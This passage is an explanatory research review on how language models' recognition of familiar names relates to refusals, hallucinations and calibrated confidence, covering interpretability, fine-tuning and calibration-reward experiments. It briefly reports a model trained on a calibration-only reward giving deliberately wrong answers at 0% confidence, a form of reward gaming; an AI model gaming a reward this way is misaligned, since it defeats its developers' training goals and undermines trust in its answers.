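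The directions seem to track more than how predictable the next piece of text is. Famous names are easier to predict, but the directions' activity hardly correlated with token probability, at 0.07 or less. The signals are far from perfect, though. On 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the unknown-name direction was active for only 53% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The known-name direction was active for 6% in the smaller model and 22% in the larger one, perhaps because some titles resembled familiar ones.

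### Making a model decline or invent

Further training encourages the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline to answer when it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown names while steering it with each direction. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller model decline almost every time, and also made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

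Adding the known-name direction had a weaker effect. It made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss, but overall the model declined only slightly less often, and in Llama 3.1 8B refusals didn't fall at all. So the experiments give stronger evidence that unfamiliarity makes a model decline than that familiarity makes it claim knowledge it lacks. The steering was also extreme, since the added vector had about twice the magnitude of the model's own activation vector.

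The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their directions changed how often the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that later training linked this distinction to declining.

Recognition also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, copy facts from a person's name to the position where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the known-name direction increased that weight, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced it. Recognition may influence both whether the model answers and how much its answer depends on what it has learned about the name.

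### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used attribution graphs, a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). They replaced part of the model with a more interpretable substitute, made of features that resemble the directions of a sparse autoencoder. For a single prompt, they then mapped which features strengthened or weakened one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing the same features in the real model.

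Claude didn't know the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, outside a chat, it guessed pickleball. When they asked about his sport in a chat, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him. The graph showed that features common to all chats activate a group of "can't answer" features. In this account, declining is therefore the default, and features for unfamiliar names reinforce it.

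The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

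The Batkin experiment resembles one by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, in which people who were led to think more highly of their geographical knowledge claimed to know more invented places. In both cases, a change in apparent knowledge produced false claims without adding any information. But the account of Claude is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

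### A familiar name with a missing fact

In the most relevant example, Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Substantially weakening these features made Claude decline.

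So Claude seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it could not reliably name one of his papers. This is only one example. The weaker activity might mean that Claude was less confident about Karpathy than about Jordan, but the researchers recorded only whether it declined to answer, not how confident it was.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests the same situation on a larger scale, with 12,293 factual prompts for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One example of a mistake is completing a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with Chicago, a city he is strongly associated with but was not born in. To find such mistakes, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted a mistake as built on a real association if the probabilities changed more than they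 did for the average correct answer.

Llama's token probabilities could not distinguish mistakes built on real associations from correct answers (AUROC 0.49), but they worked much better for the other mistakes (0.86). A classifier that read the model's internal state did better on both kinds, at 0.69 and 0.93, though mistakes built on real associations were still much harder to detect. When the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that had produced these mistakes, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind, compared with 82% when they trained and tested it on the other kind. The labelling may exaggerate the contrast, because blocking a name probably changes the output most when the model was confident to begin with.

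These mistakes also don't have to make a model overconfident. If all the correct answers came from real associations too, the previous section's table implies that 79% of answers based on real associations were right for the most popular subjects and about 83% for the least popular, although rounding makes the second figure uncertain. A model that gave every such answer 80% confidence would be close to calibrated on both groups, even though its confidence could not show which answers were wrong.

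### Where overconfidence should be greatest

If recognising a name makes a model answer confidently, the model is most likely to be confidently wrong when it recognises the name but does not know the detail asked about. It should decline when its training data does not cover the topic and answer correctly when coverage is full. Overconfidence might therefore peak at moderate coverage, provided the model is allowed to decline.

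Suppose a model gives 90% confidence when it recognises a name and 10% when it doesn't, and that it never knows the answer for a name it doesn't recognise. The figures below are invented:

| | Little coverage | Moderate coverage | Heavy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names recognised | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| Answers known | 1% | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions, if it declines unrecognised names | 4 | 40 | 10 |
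| Overconfidence on the questions it answers | +70 points | +40 points | 0 |
| Overconfidence if it must answer everything | +13 points | +34 points | 0 |

Users would see the most wrong answers about moderately covered names. If the model has to answer every question, as in many benchmarks, it is also most overconfident about these names. But if it can decline, it is most overconfident in its few answers about barely covered names, because it knows the answer for only one in five of the barely covered names it recognises. If it knew the answer for four in five, it would be overconfident by only 10 points when answering about them.

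Models can also make these mistakes about heavily covered people, since some details about them appear in few texts. The prediction is therefore about the gap between how familiar a name is and how much the model knows about the particular detail. Counting the text that mentions the name cannot measure that gap.

### Do newer models work the same way?

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar recognition signal in Qwen3.6-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, so the signal is not limited to small models from 2024. The best single direction separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.89, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vicentino concludes that steering with such directions induces false answers but does not improve calibration.

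Models can also give false answers about names they don't recognise. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests 15 kinds of question about made-up subjects, which a model should always decline to answer. Models often invented answers anyway, most often for the kinds of question where a single simple transformation can turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Such a transformation may let the model produce a plausible answer for any name, even one it has never seen.

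Models also differ in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compares what many models write about people and projects that are more or less widely recognised. The models often declined when the name was little known and almost never when it was among the best known, as the circuit account predicts. But one group of models always wrote a confident-looking biography, even for little-known names.

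Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found almost the reverse of Claude's default in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's inclination to answer just before it wrote its first token:

$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{decline}}$$

Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score the model gave to any token that could begin an answer, and $z_{\text{decline}}$ is the highest score for a token that could begin a phrase such as "don't know". A positive $\Delta$ means the model scores answering above declining. On unanswerable questions, the push towards answering grew through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up declining. The components that opposed it mostly acted later and were often too weak to offset it. On average, $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

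The unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked the text needed to answer them, so they did not test whether the models recognised names. Claude may also have had more training in when to decline. Still, Nguyen and colleagues give a reason not to assume that every chatbot declines by default. A small network that read the relevant components was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of $\Delta$, so the models contained information about unanswerability that they did not fully use.

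### From declining to confidence

Most of these experiments measure whether a model declines to answer. This reveals little about its calibration, because two models that decline the same questions can answer the rest with very different confidence.

The measurement by Ferrando and colleagues that comes closest to confidence is a question asking Gemma whether it is sure it knows a given player, film, city or song. They compared the scores for "yes" and "no". If the difference is $\Delta_{\text{yes}}$, the probability of "yes" when only those two answers count is

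$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_{\text{yes}}}}$$

Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the known-name direction made it favour "yes" slightly more. The experiment shows that recognition can affect a graded measure of confidence. But this measures confidence in knowing the person or thing, and a model could correctly favour "yes" for a player while getting the player's birthplace wrong.

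Token probabilities give some evidence about the answers themselves. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports entropies of 1.5 to 2.5 for real inventors and 3.4 to 6.3 for fictional ones, so the model spread its probability over fewer continuations when the name was real. The paper notes that entropy cannot distinguish confident recall from confident invention. The lower entropy for real names could be entirely appropriate, since the model knows more about them.

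A model's internal state also contains other information about whether its answer is likely to be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a different direction in an earlier Gemma chat model that separated its correct answers from its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. Using 16 sets of questions, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct (*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*). A classifier trained on one set often did little better than chance on another, although those trained on mathematics questions also worked on other mathematics questions. Name recognition is therefore probably one of several signals that could affect confidence, and its influence may be much smaller on questions that don't depend on knowing a particular person or thing.

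## Does fine-tuning raise confidence most on what a model already knows?

The signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones seem to exist before a model is trained as a chatbot, but further training changes how confident it is in its answers. Fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer makes it more overconfident than fine-tuning it on questions it gets wrong. This finding concerns the training examples, not the topics people later ask about, so it doesn't show that models are more overconfident on the topics their training data covers best. Fine-tuned models tested on several subjects are often almost certain of their answers on all of them, which makes them most overconfident on the subjects they answer least accurately.

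### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) helped establish that the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice answers are often well calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the base model was also well calibrated, but that its calibration got worse after further training.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to answers that models write themselves. They took 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. Confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence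 were well calibrated.

Their explanation starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. With $a$ for accuracy and $c$ for confidence, the part of the loss that depends on confidence is

$$L(c)=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

If a model's preferred answer is right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696 at 70% confidence and 0.673 at 60%. The model could therefore reduce its loss by giving less probability to every wording of that answer whenever it is 70% confident. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn.

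To make the adjustment, the model needs to estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word, but it doesn't need to identify the right one. It can often make this estimate for a capital city but not for a long calculation. When base models wrote out their working on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school word problems, the most common answer across 50 attempts was almost always right, but many attempts ended in a different one.

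The same reasoning suggests that base models should be calibrated on familiar and obscure topics separately. If a model were overconfident by 10 points about famous films and underconfident by 10 about obscure ones, it could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on the famous films and raising it on the obscure ones. Gemma's base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so this adjustment may be easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this directly, but their base models' calibration error did not depend on accuracy, and the models were well calibrated on both ordinary trivia and the much harder SimpleQA. They would expect worse calibration on common misconceptions.

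### What instruction training changes

The argument applies only to training that rewards accurate probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, uses the same loss as the original training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

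Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked how much of the damage comes from the training and how much from the chat format. They tested six open models on MMLU, the test with 57 academic subjects, and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. The averages are:

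| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Instruction tuning caused most of the increase, which was larger for the smaller and less accurate model in each of the three families. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B, which got 58% right after tuning, and from 0.10 to 0.25 for Gemma 3 27B, which got 74% right. If fine-tuning mainly inflated confidence in what models already know, one might expect a larger increase in the more accurate models, although a less accurate model also has more room to be overconfident.

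Base models lose their good calibration when they state their confidence in words. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each option in turn, average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. The gap on MMLU averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured confidence, and was 8 to 22 points for GPT-5.2. They presented every option as the model's own, including ones it would not have chosen, so the gap may be different for answers a model produces itself. They pooled the subjects, so the results can't show whether this bias is stronger on familiar ones.

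A base model's confidence can help calibrate its tuned version. Luo and colleagues adjusted the tuned model's confidence to match the base model's, using only questions on which the two gave the same answer. This reduced Gemma 3 12B's average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 0.24 to 0.09 without an answer key. When the two models disagreed, the base model's confidence in the tuned model's answer was usually too low, because tuning had often improved the answer.

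### Training on known and unknown examples

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested whether a model's existing knowledge causes fine-tuning to harm its calibration. They sorted the training questions using a method from Gekhman and colleagues (2024). The model answered each question after ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. It gave its most probable answer and also answers sampled with some randomness. A question counted as known if the most probable answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues left out the questions in between.

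They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. They used six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions of 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. Accuracy showed no regular trend, but ECE rose with the share of known questions, on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. Even the model trained on the 4:1 mixture had a higher ECE than the one trained on no known questions. The pattern also appeared in three other models and with other training questions, including medical ones without answer options.

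When the model was trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. When the model was trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, discrimination (AUROC) was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the answers to known questions agree with what the model learned before fine-tuning, so it fits them quickly, and further training only makes it more confident. The loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Raising $p$ is the only way to reduce the loss, which falls from 0.105 at 90% to 0.010 at 99%. On an unknown question, training first has to shift probability away from the answer the model originally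 rated most likely.

The way the questions were sorted may account for much of the result. The model's first answer to a known question is always right, so 100% confidence is appropriate on those questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of a test right with 80% confidence. Training it only on the known questions, which are easier for it than the test as a whole, rewards it for raising its confidence to 100%. That would make it overconfident by 20 points on the full test.

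The unknown questions are unrepresentative in the opposite direction. A model guessing at random among four options would get all ten independent attempts wrong only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). The model therefore probably preferred a wrong option consistently on many of the unknown questions, and training on those teaches it that its first answer is unreliable. This objection is weaker for the medical questions without options, because a guess would rarely be right.

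### Correcting only what the model knows

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CogCalib, discourages high confidence on known examples and leaves the others alone:

$$\text{loss}=\text{usual loss}+I\,\alpha\times\text{calibration loss}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $I$ is 1 if the model already gives the right answer a high enough probability and 0 otherwise. The cutoff for this probability changes during training because questions unknown at the start can become known. The calibration loss can take several forms, including the label smoothing that Huang and colleagues used.

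Across seven tasks, CogCalib reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, the version with label smoothing reduced ECE from 0.112 to 0.025, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the same correction to every example, or to a random selection, gave lower accuracy, apparently because it weakened the training signal on examples the model had not yet learned.

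Deleting known examples, a simpler approach, did not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another science test, but worsened it on OpenBookQA, although accuracy rose as more were removed. Deletion also shrinks the training set, whereas the six mixtures were all the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect that the best proportion varies by dataset.

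### More false answers but less overconfidence

Gekhman and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They found that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can make it produce more falsehoods. Wang and colleagues found that unknown examples are better for calibration. Both can be true, as these invented figures show:

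| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 75% | 92% | +17 points |
| Unknown facts | 68% | 71% | +3 points |

The second model gives 32 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 25, but its confidence is a much better guide to how often it is wrong.

The tests also differ, because Wang and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, on which a model can pick a wrong option but cannot invent an answer. Their results are therefore not a good reason to add unfamiliar facts to a chatbot's training to improve its calibration. Correcting confidence on the examples the model already knows avoids the risk that unfamiliar facts will lead it to invent answers.

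### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and usually receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stating too much confidence does not lower the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

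$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, and it then equals $p^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer. Rewarding calibration alone is dangerous, because a model can give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to zero and calibration was perfect.

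They trained Qwen2.5 7B in two domains. One was a version of HotpotQA, in which the model answers from supplied paragraphs and some of the evidence may be missing. The other was mathematics. They then tested each trained model on its own domain and on several others:

| Training | ECE in the training domain | ECE in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| None (before HotpotQA) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
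| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| None (before mathematics) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, calibration reward | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The ordinary reward worsened calibration outside the training domain and improved it inside, but only because the model became more accurate there. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model was almost always certain, so its expected calibration error (ECE) matched its error rate. It got 63% right in the training domain, with an ECE of 0.37, and 54% right elsewhere, with an ECE of 0.46.

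The calibration reward hardly changed accuracy on HotpotQA, which stayed near 62%. Much of its benefit carried over to other domains, though the ECE there, 0.21, is still high, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the benefit came from having the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that analysis, the model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

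*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) added a second confidence score, for the reasoning that leads to the answer. The method penalises high confidence in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and a gap between the two scores when the answer is right. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on three sets of factual questions. ECE was 0.56 with the ordinary reward, 0.23 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.19 with the new method. Accuracy stayed at about 40%, so ECE fell because the model's confidence matched its accuracy better.

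Results on individual mathematics tests show that an improved average can hide poor calibration on easy questions. The figures below are for the same model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. The last column is mean confidence, estimated from accuracy and ECE on the assumption that the model was overconfident on the three hardest tests. It must have been underconfident on GSM8K, because its ECE there was larger than its 10% error rate, and its overconfidence could not exceed that rate.

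| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90% | 0.24 | 66% |
| Big-Math (source of the training problems) | 66% | 0.03 | 63–69% |
| MATH-500 | 57% | 0.10 | 67% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 55% | 0.13 | 68% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 7% | 0.57 | 64% |

The model seems to have learned its average accuracy on the training problems and stated roughly that figure as its confidence on every test. It was therefore underconfident on the easy problems and very overconfident on the hardest ones. With the ordinary reward, ECE was only 0.10 on the school problems, because the model's accuracy there nearly justified its near-certainty. The two competition tests have only 40 and 30 problems, but the drop in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

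With the same reward, Qwen3 8B, a stronger model, did better. Its ECE on the school problems was 0.07, and Lee and Lee's method reduced it to 0.03. Damani and colleagues' model used a wide range of confidence values on HotpotQA, so their reward does not always produce nearly constant confidence. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training with calibration rewards, stated confidence on programming tasks clusters around a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers.

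### Known examples are not the same as familiar topics

Wang and colleagues changed what a model trained on and kept the test questions the same. Testing whether models are more overconfident on familiar topics requires comparing one model's answers across topics with different amounts of training text. Wang and colleagues also counted questions as known if the model answered them correctly, which doesn't measure how much training text covered the topic. A model can get some questions right on a sparsely covered topic and others wrong on a heavily covered one.

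The extra confidence from known examples also appeared on the tests about other subjects. A general rise like this need not be larger on familiar topics. If fine-tuning added 10 points of confidence everywhere and left accuracy unchanged, overconfidence would rise by 10 points on both famous and obscure films.

Wang and colleagues' detailed results allow a rough comparison between test subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on all of the OpenBookQA training data, Llama 3 8B had these results on that test, an easy science test and four groups of subjects from MMLU. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives an estimate of mean confidence:

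| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 0.11 | 96% |
| ARC-Easy | 84% | 0.14 | 98% |
| Culture | 80% | 0.18 | 97% |
| Business | 79% | 0.18 | 98% |
| History | 78% | 0.19 | 97% |
| Psychology | 73% | 0.23 | 97% |

The model's confidence was nearly the same on every test, so it was more overconfident where it made more errors. Overconfidence was lowest on OpenBookQA, the test closest to the training examples, and highest in psychology, where the model got the fewest answers right. If the model was less confident in psychology than in the other subjects before fine-tuning, its confidence must have risen most there, which would be the opposite of rising most on what it already knew. But the results don't include its confidence before fine-tuning, and nobody measured how much text on each subject it was trained on.

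The pattern is less regular when models learn to write their own answers. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, the same estimate of mean confidence ranged from 72% on OpenBookQA to 89% on health questions. Law had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE, at 0.29. OpenBookQA had the lowest ECE, at 0.13, although the model was more accurate on health, economics and ARC-Challenge questions.

Other training experiments leave the same gap. An experiment that specialised models in a single programming language did not report overconfidence in the usual sense, and one that repeated invented biographies late in training did not compare confidence in an answer with its accuracy. Huang and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning raised confidence more in English than in Yoruba is more relevant, but their tuning examples were also closer to English, which may explain the difference.

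## What does a link between familiarity and confidence prove, and how could it be tested?

Models are usually more confident about familiar topics, as they should be if they also get more questions about those topics right. A correlation between familiarity and confidence is therefore not evidence of bias. Familiarity biases confidence only if it raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy. Researchers can test this by taking answers that a model gave with the same confidence and checking whether those on familiar topics are wrong more often.

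Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 answers about famous films and 100 about obscure ones. If 80 are right in each group, knowing whether a film is famous doesn't help predict whether the answer is right. If 70 of the famous ones and 90 of the obscure ones are right, the model is overconfident about famous films and underconfident about obscure ones. It would still look perfectly calibrated overall, because 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%, are right.

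### A regression of correctness on confidence and coverage

Logistic regression extends this comparison to every level of confidence. Let $\hat p$ be the model's confidence, let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $F$ be coverage, measured as the base-10 logarithm of the number of relevant documents minus its average. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_1L+\beta_2F+\beta_3LF,\qquad L=\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

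$L$ is the log-odds of the model's confidence, so $L$ is 0 at 50% confidence and about 2.2 at 90%. If a model is calibrated at every level of coverage, $\beta_1$ is 1 and the other coefficients are 0.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ both zero | Coverage predicts nothing about errors beyond what confidence predicts |
| $\beta_2$ negative | At 50% confidence, well-covered answers are right less often, as the original claim implies |
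| $\beta_2$ positive | At 50% confidence, well-covered answers are right more often, as the rival prediction implies |
| $\beta_3$ negative | Accuracy rises less steeply with confidence on well-covered topics |
| $\beta_3$ positive | Accuracy rises more steeply with confidence on well-covered topics |

The coefficient $\beta_2$ describes the effect of coverage only for answers given with 50% confidence. At other levels, the effect is $\beta_2+\beta_3L$. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0, $\beta_1$ is 1 and $\beta_2$ is −0.3. On topics with ten times the average amount of text, answers given with 50% confidence are right 43% of the time, and if $\beta_3$ is 0, those given with 90% confidence are right 87% of the time. But if $\beta_3$ is 0.2, the answers given with 90% confidence are right 91% of the time, so the model is overconfident at 50% and slightly underconfident at 90%. Researchers should therefore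 report the effect at the confidence levels the model uses.

The same equation can test all three versions of the claim, because $F$ can be the coverage of a whole field, the coverage of a particular question, or the popularity of the answer the model gave. Each test must include right answers as well as wrong ones, since even a calibrated model makes its most confident mistakes on the kinds of questions it answers most accurately.

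Noise in confidence can also produce a positive $\beta_2$. Suppose every answer on a familiar topic has an 80% chance of being right, and the model randomly states either 70% or 90% confidence. On a sparse topic, every answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states either 50% or 70%. Mean overconfidence is zero on both topics. Yet among answers given with 70% confidence, 80% are right on the familiar topic and 60% on the sparse one. A study should therefore report the unadjusted difference in mean overconfidence between the topics alongside the regression. A negative $\beta_2$ is harder to explain by noise, because noise raises the coefficient when familiar topics are easier.

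In the closest published test, Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network on confidence and co-occurrence. Adding co-occurrence also improved discrimination for models the network had not seen, raising AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861. A neural network has no single coefficient whose sign can be checked, but their comparison of right and wrong answers about films suggests a positive one, which favours the rival prediction. The models' own estimates of co-occurrence were much less useful than counts from Wikipedia.

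### Other explanations for a remaining link

Even if coverage still predicts errors after accounting for confidence, the amount of training text may not be the cause. The most obvious alternative is question difficulty, and one way to control for it is to measure it separately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer each of 1,000 factual questions 20 times with the options in different positions, and used the share of right answers as the question's difficulty. They then used confidence, difficulty, the question's wording, and how closely retrieved reference text matched the question to predict when models would decline to answer.

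The same controls would suit a regression of correctness, but if a question is hard because few people have written about it, controlling for difficulty removes part of the effect of coverage. Reporting the results with and without that control would show how much of the effect it removes. The match with retrieved text had a correlation of only 0.03 with difficulty. Either the availability of text hardly affects how hard these questions are or, more likely, the match is a poor measure of coverage.

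Flawed measures of coverage can hide a real effect or create a false one. Random errors in a count pull its coefficient towards zero, so a null result may only reflect noisy counts. Systematic errors can create a false effect. For example, if a film's title is a common word, its count will include thousands of irrelevant documents, and the model may confuse it with another film of the same name. Such films would look well covered and produce confident mistakes, which would wrongly support the claim that models are more overconfident on well-covered topics.

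Test questions and their answers may also appear in the training text. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), a calibration study based on reports from the United Nations climate panel, acknowledges that the training of some models ended before the last two reports came out, while others could have seen all three. If well-known topics have more leaked questions, models will answer those questions correctly with justified confidence, which will make any overconfidence on new questions about the same topics harder to see.

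Answer types differ too. A birth year has many more plausible values than a continent, and a long name usually gets a lower total token probability than a short one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows that format alone can greatly affect accuracy. Six models matched three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer 92% of the time when choosing among three labels, but only 26% when it had to estimate the age. The texts were the same in both formats, but three texts are too few to show how common such drops are.

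### What stated confidence measures

A link between familiarity and confidence may also depend on which kind of confidence researchers measure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

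$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The difference averaged 0.16 for stated confidence over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probability it was close to zero.

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness without being biased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers 80% confidence and the other half 60%, and commits only to the 80% answers. Its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. The difference is 0.38, more than twice Kumaran's average.

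To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that did not write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that random error in stated confidence would predict neither, but it would affect the decision if a model decides by comparing its stated confidence with a threshold. The result therefore shows that stated confidence has a component that is unrelated to correctness and persists from one prompt to the next. It is less clear whether to call this component willingness to commit or a lasting error.

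Familiarity could affect stated confidence through this component. If recognising a name makes a model more willing to answer, its stated confidence might rise on familiar topics while its token probability stays calibrated. This is still a hypothesis, because Kumaran did not measure familiarity. Token probability is also not always the better guide to correctness. In four of seven comparisons on reasoning models, stated confidence was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

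Stated confidence may also come partly from the way people write about confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the public training text of several open models. For each answer, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence figure. They estimated a document's influence by comparing two gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make a text more likely:

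$$\text{influence}=\frac{g_{\text{document}}\cdot g_{\text{response}}}{\lVert g_{\text{document}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{response}}\rVert}$$

A high value means that training on the document would push the model towards the response it gave. Documents about the question's subject had higher values than documents about confidence in about 44% of comparisons in OLMo2-13B and 59% in the smaller OLMo2-7B. The models differ less than the corresponding ratios of wins to losses, 0.78 and 1.42, might suggest.

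A more basic weakness is that the measure seems to explain little about why a model's stated confidence was 90% instead of 60%. The ratios hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation, which they take as a sign of robustness. The search also matched documents by shared words, so it could miss ones that cover the same subject in different terms.

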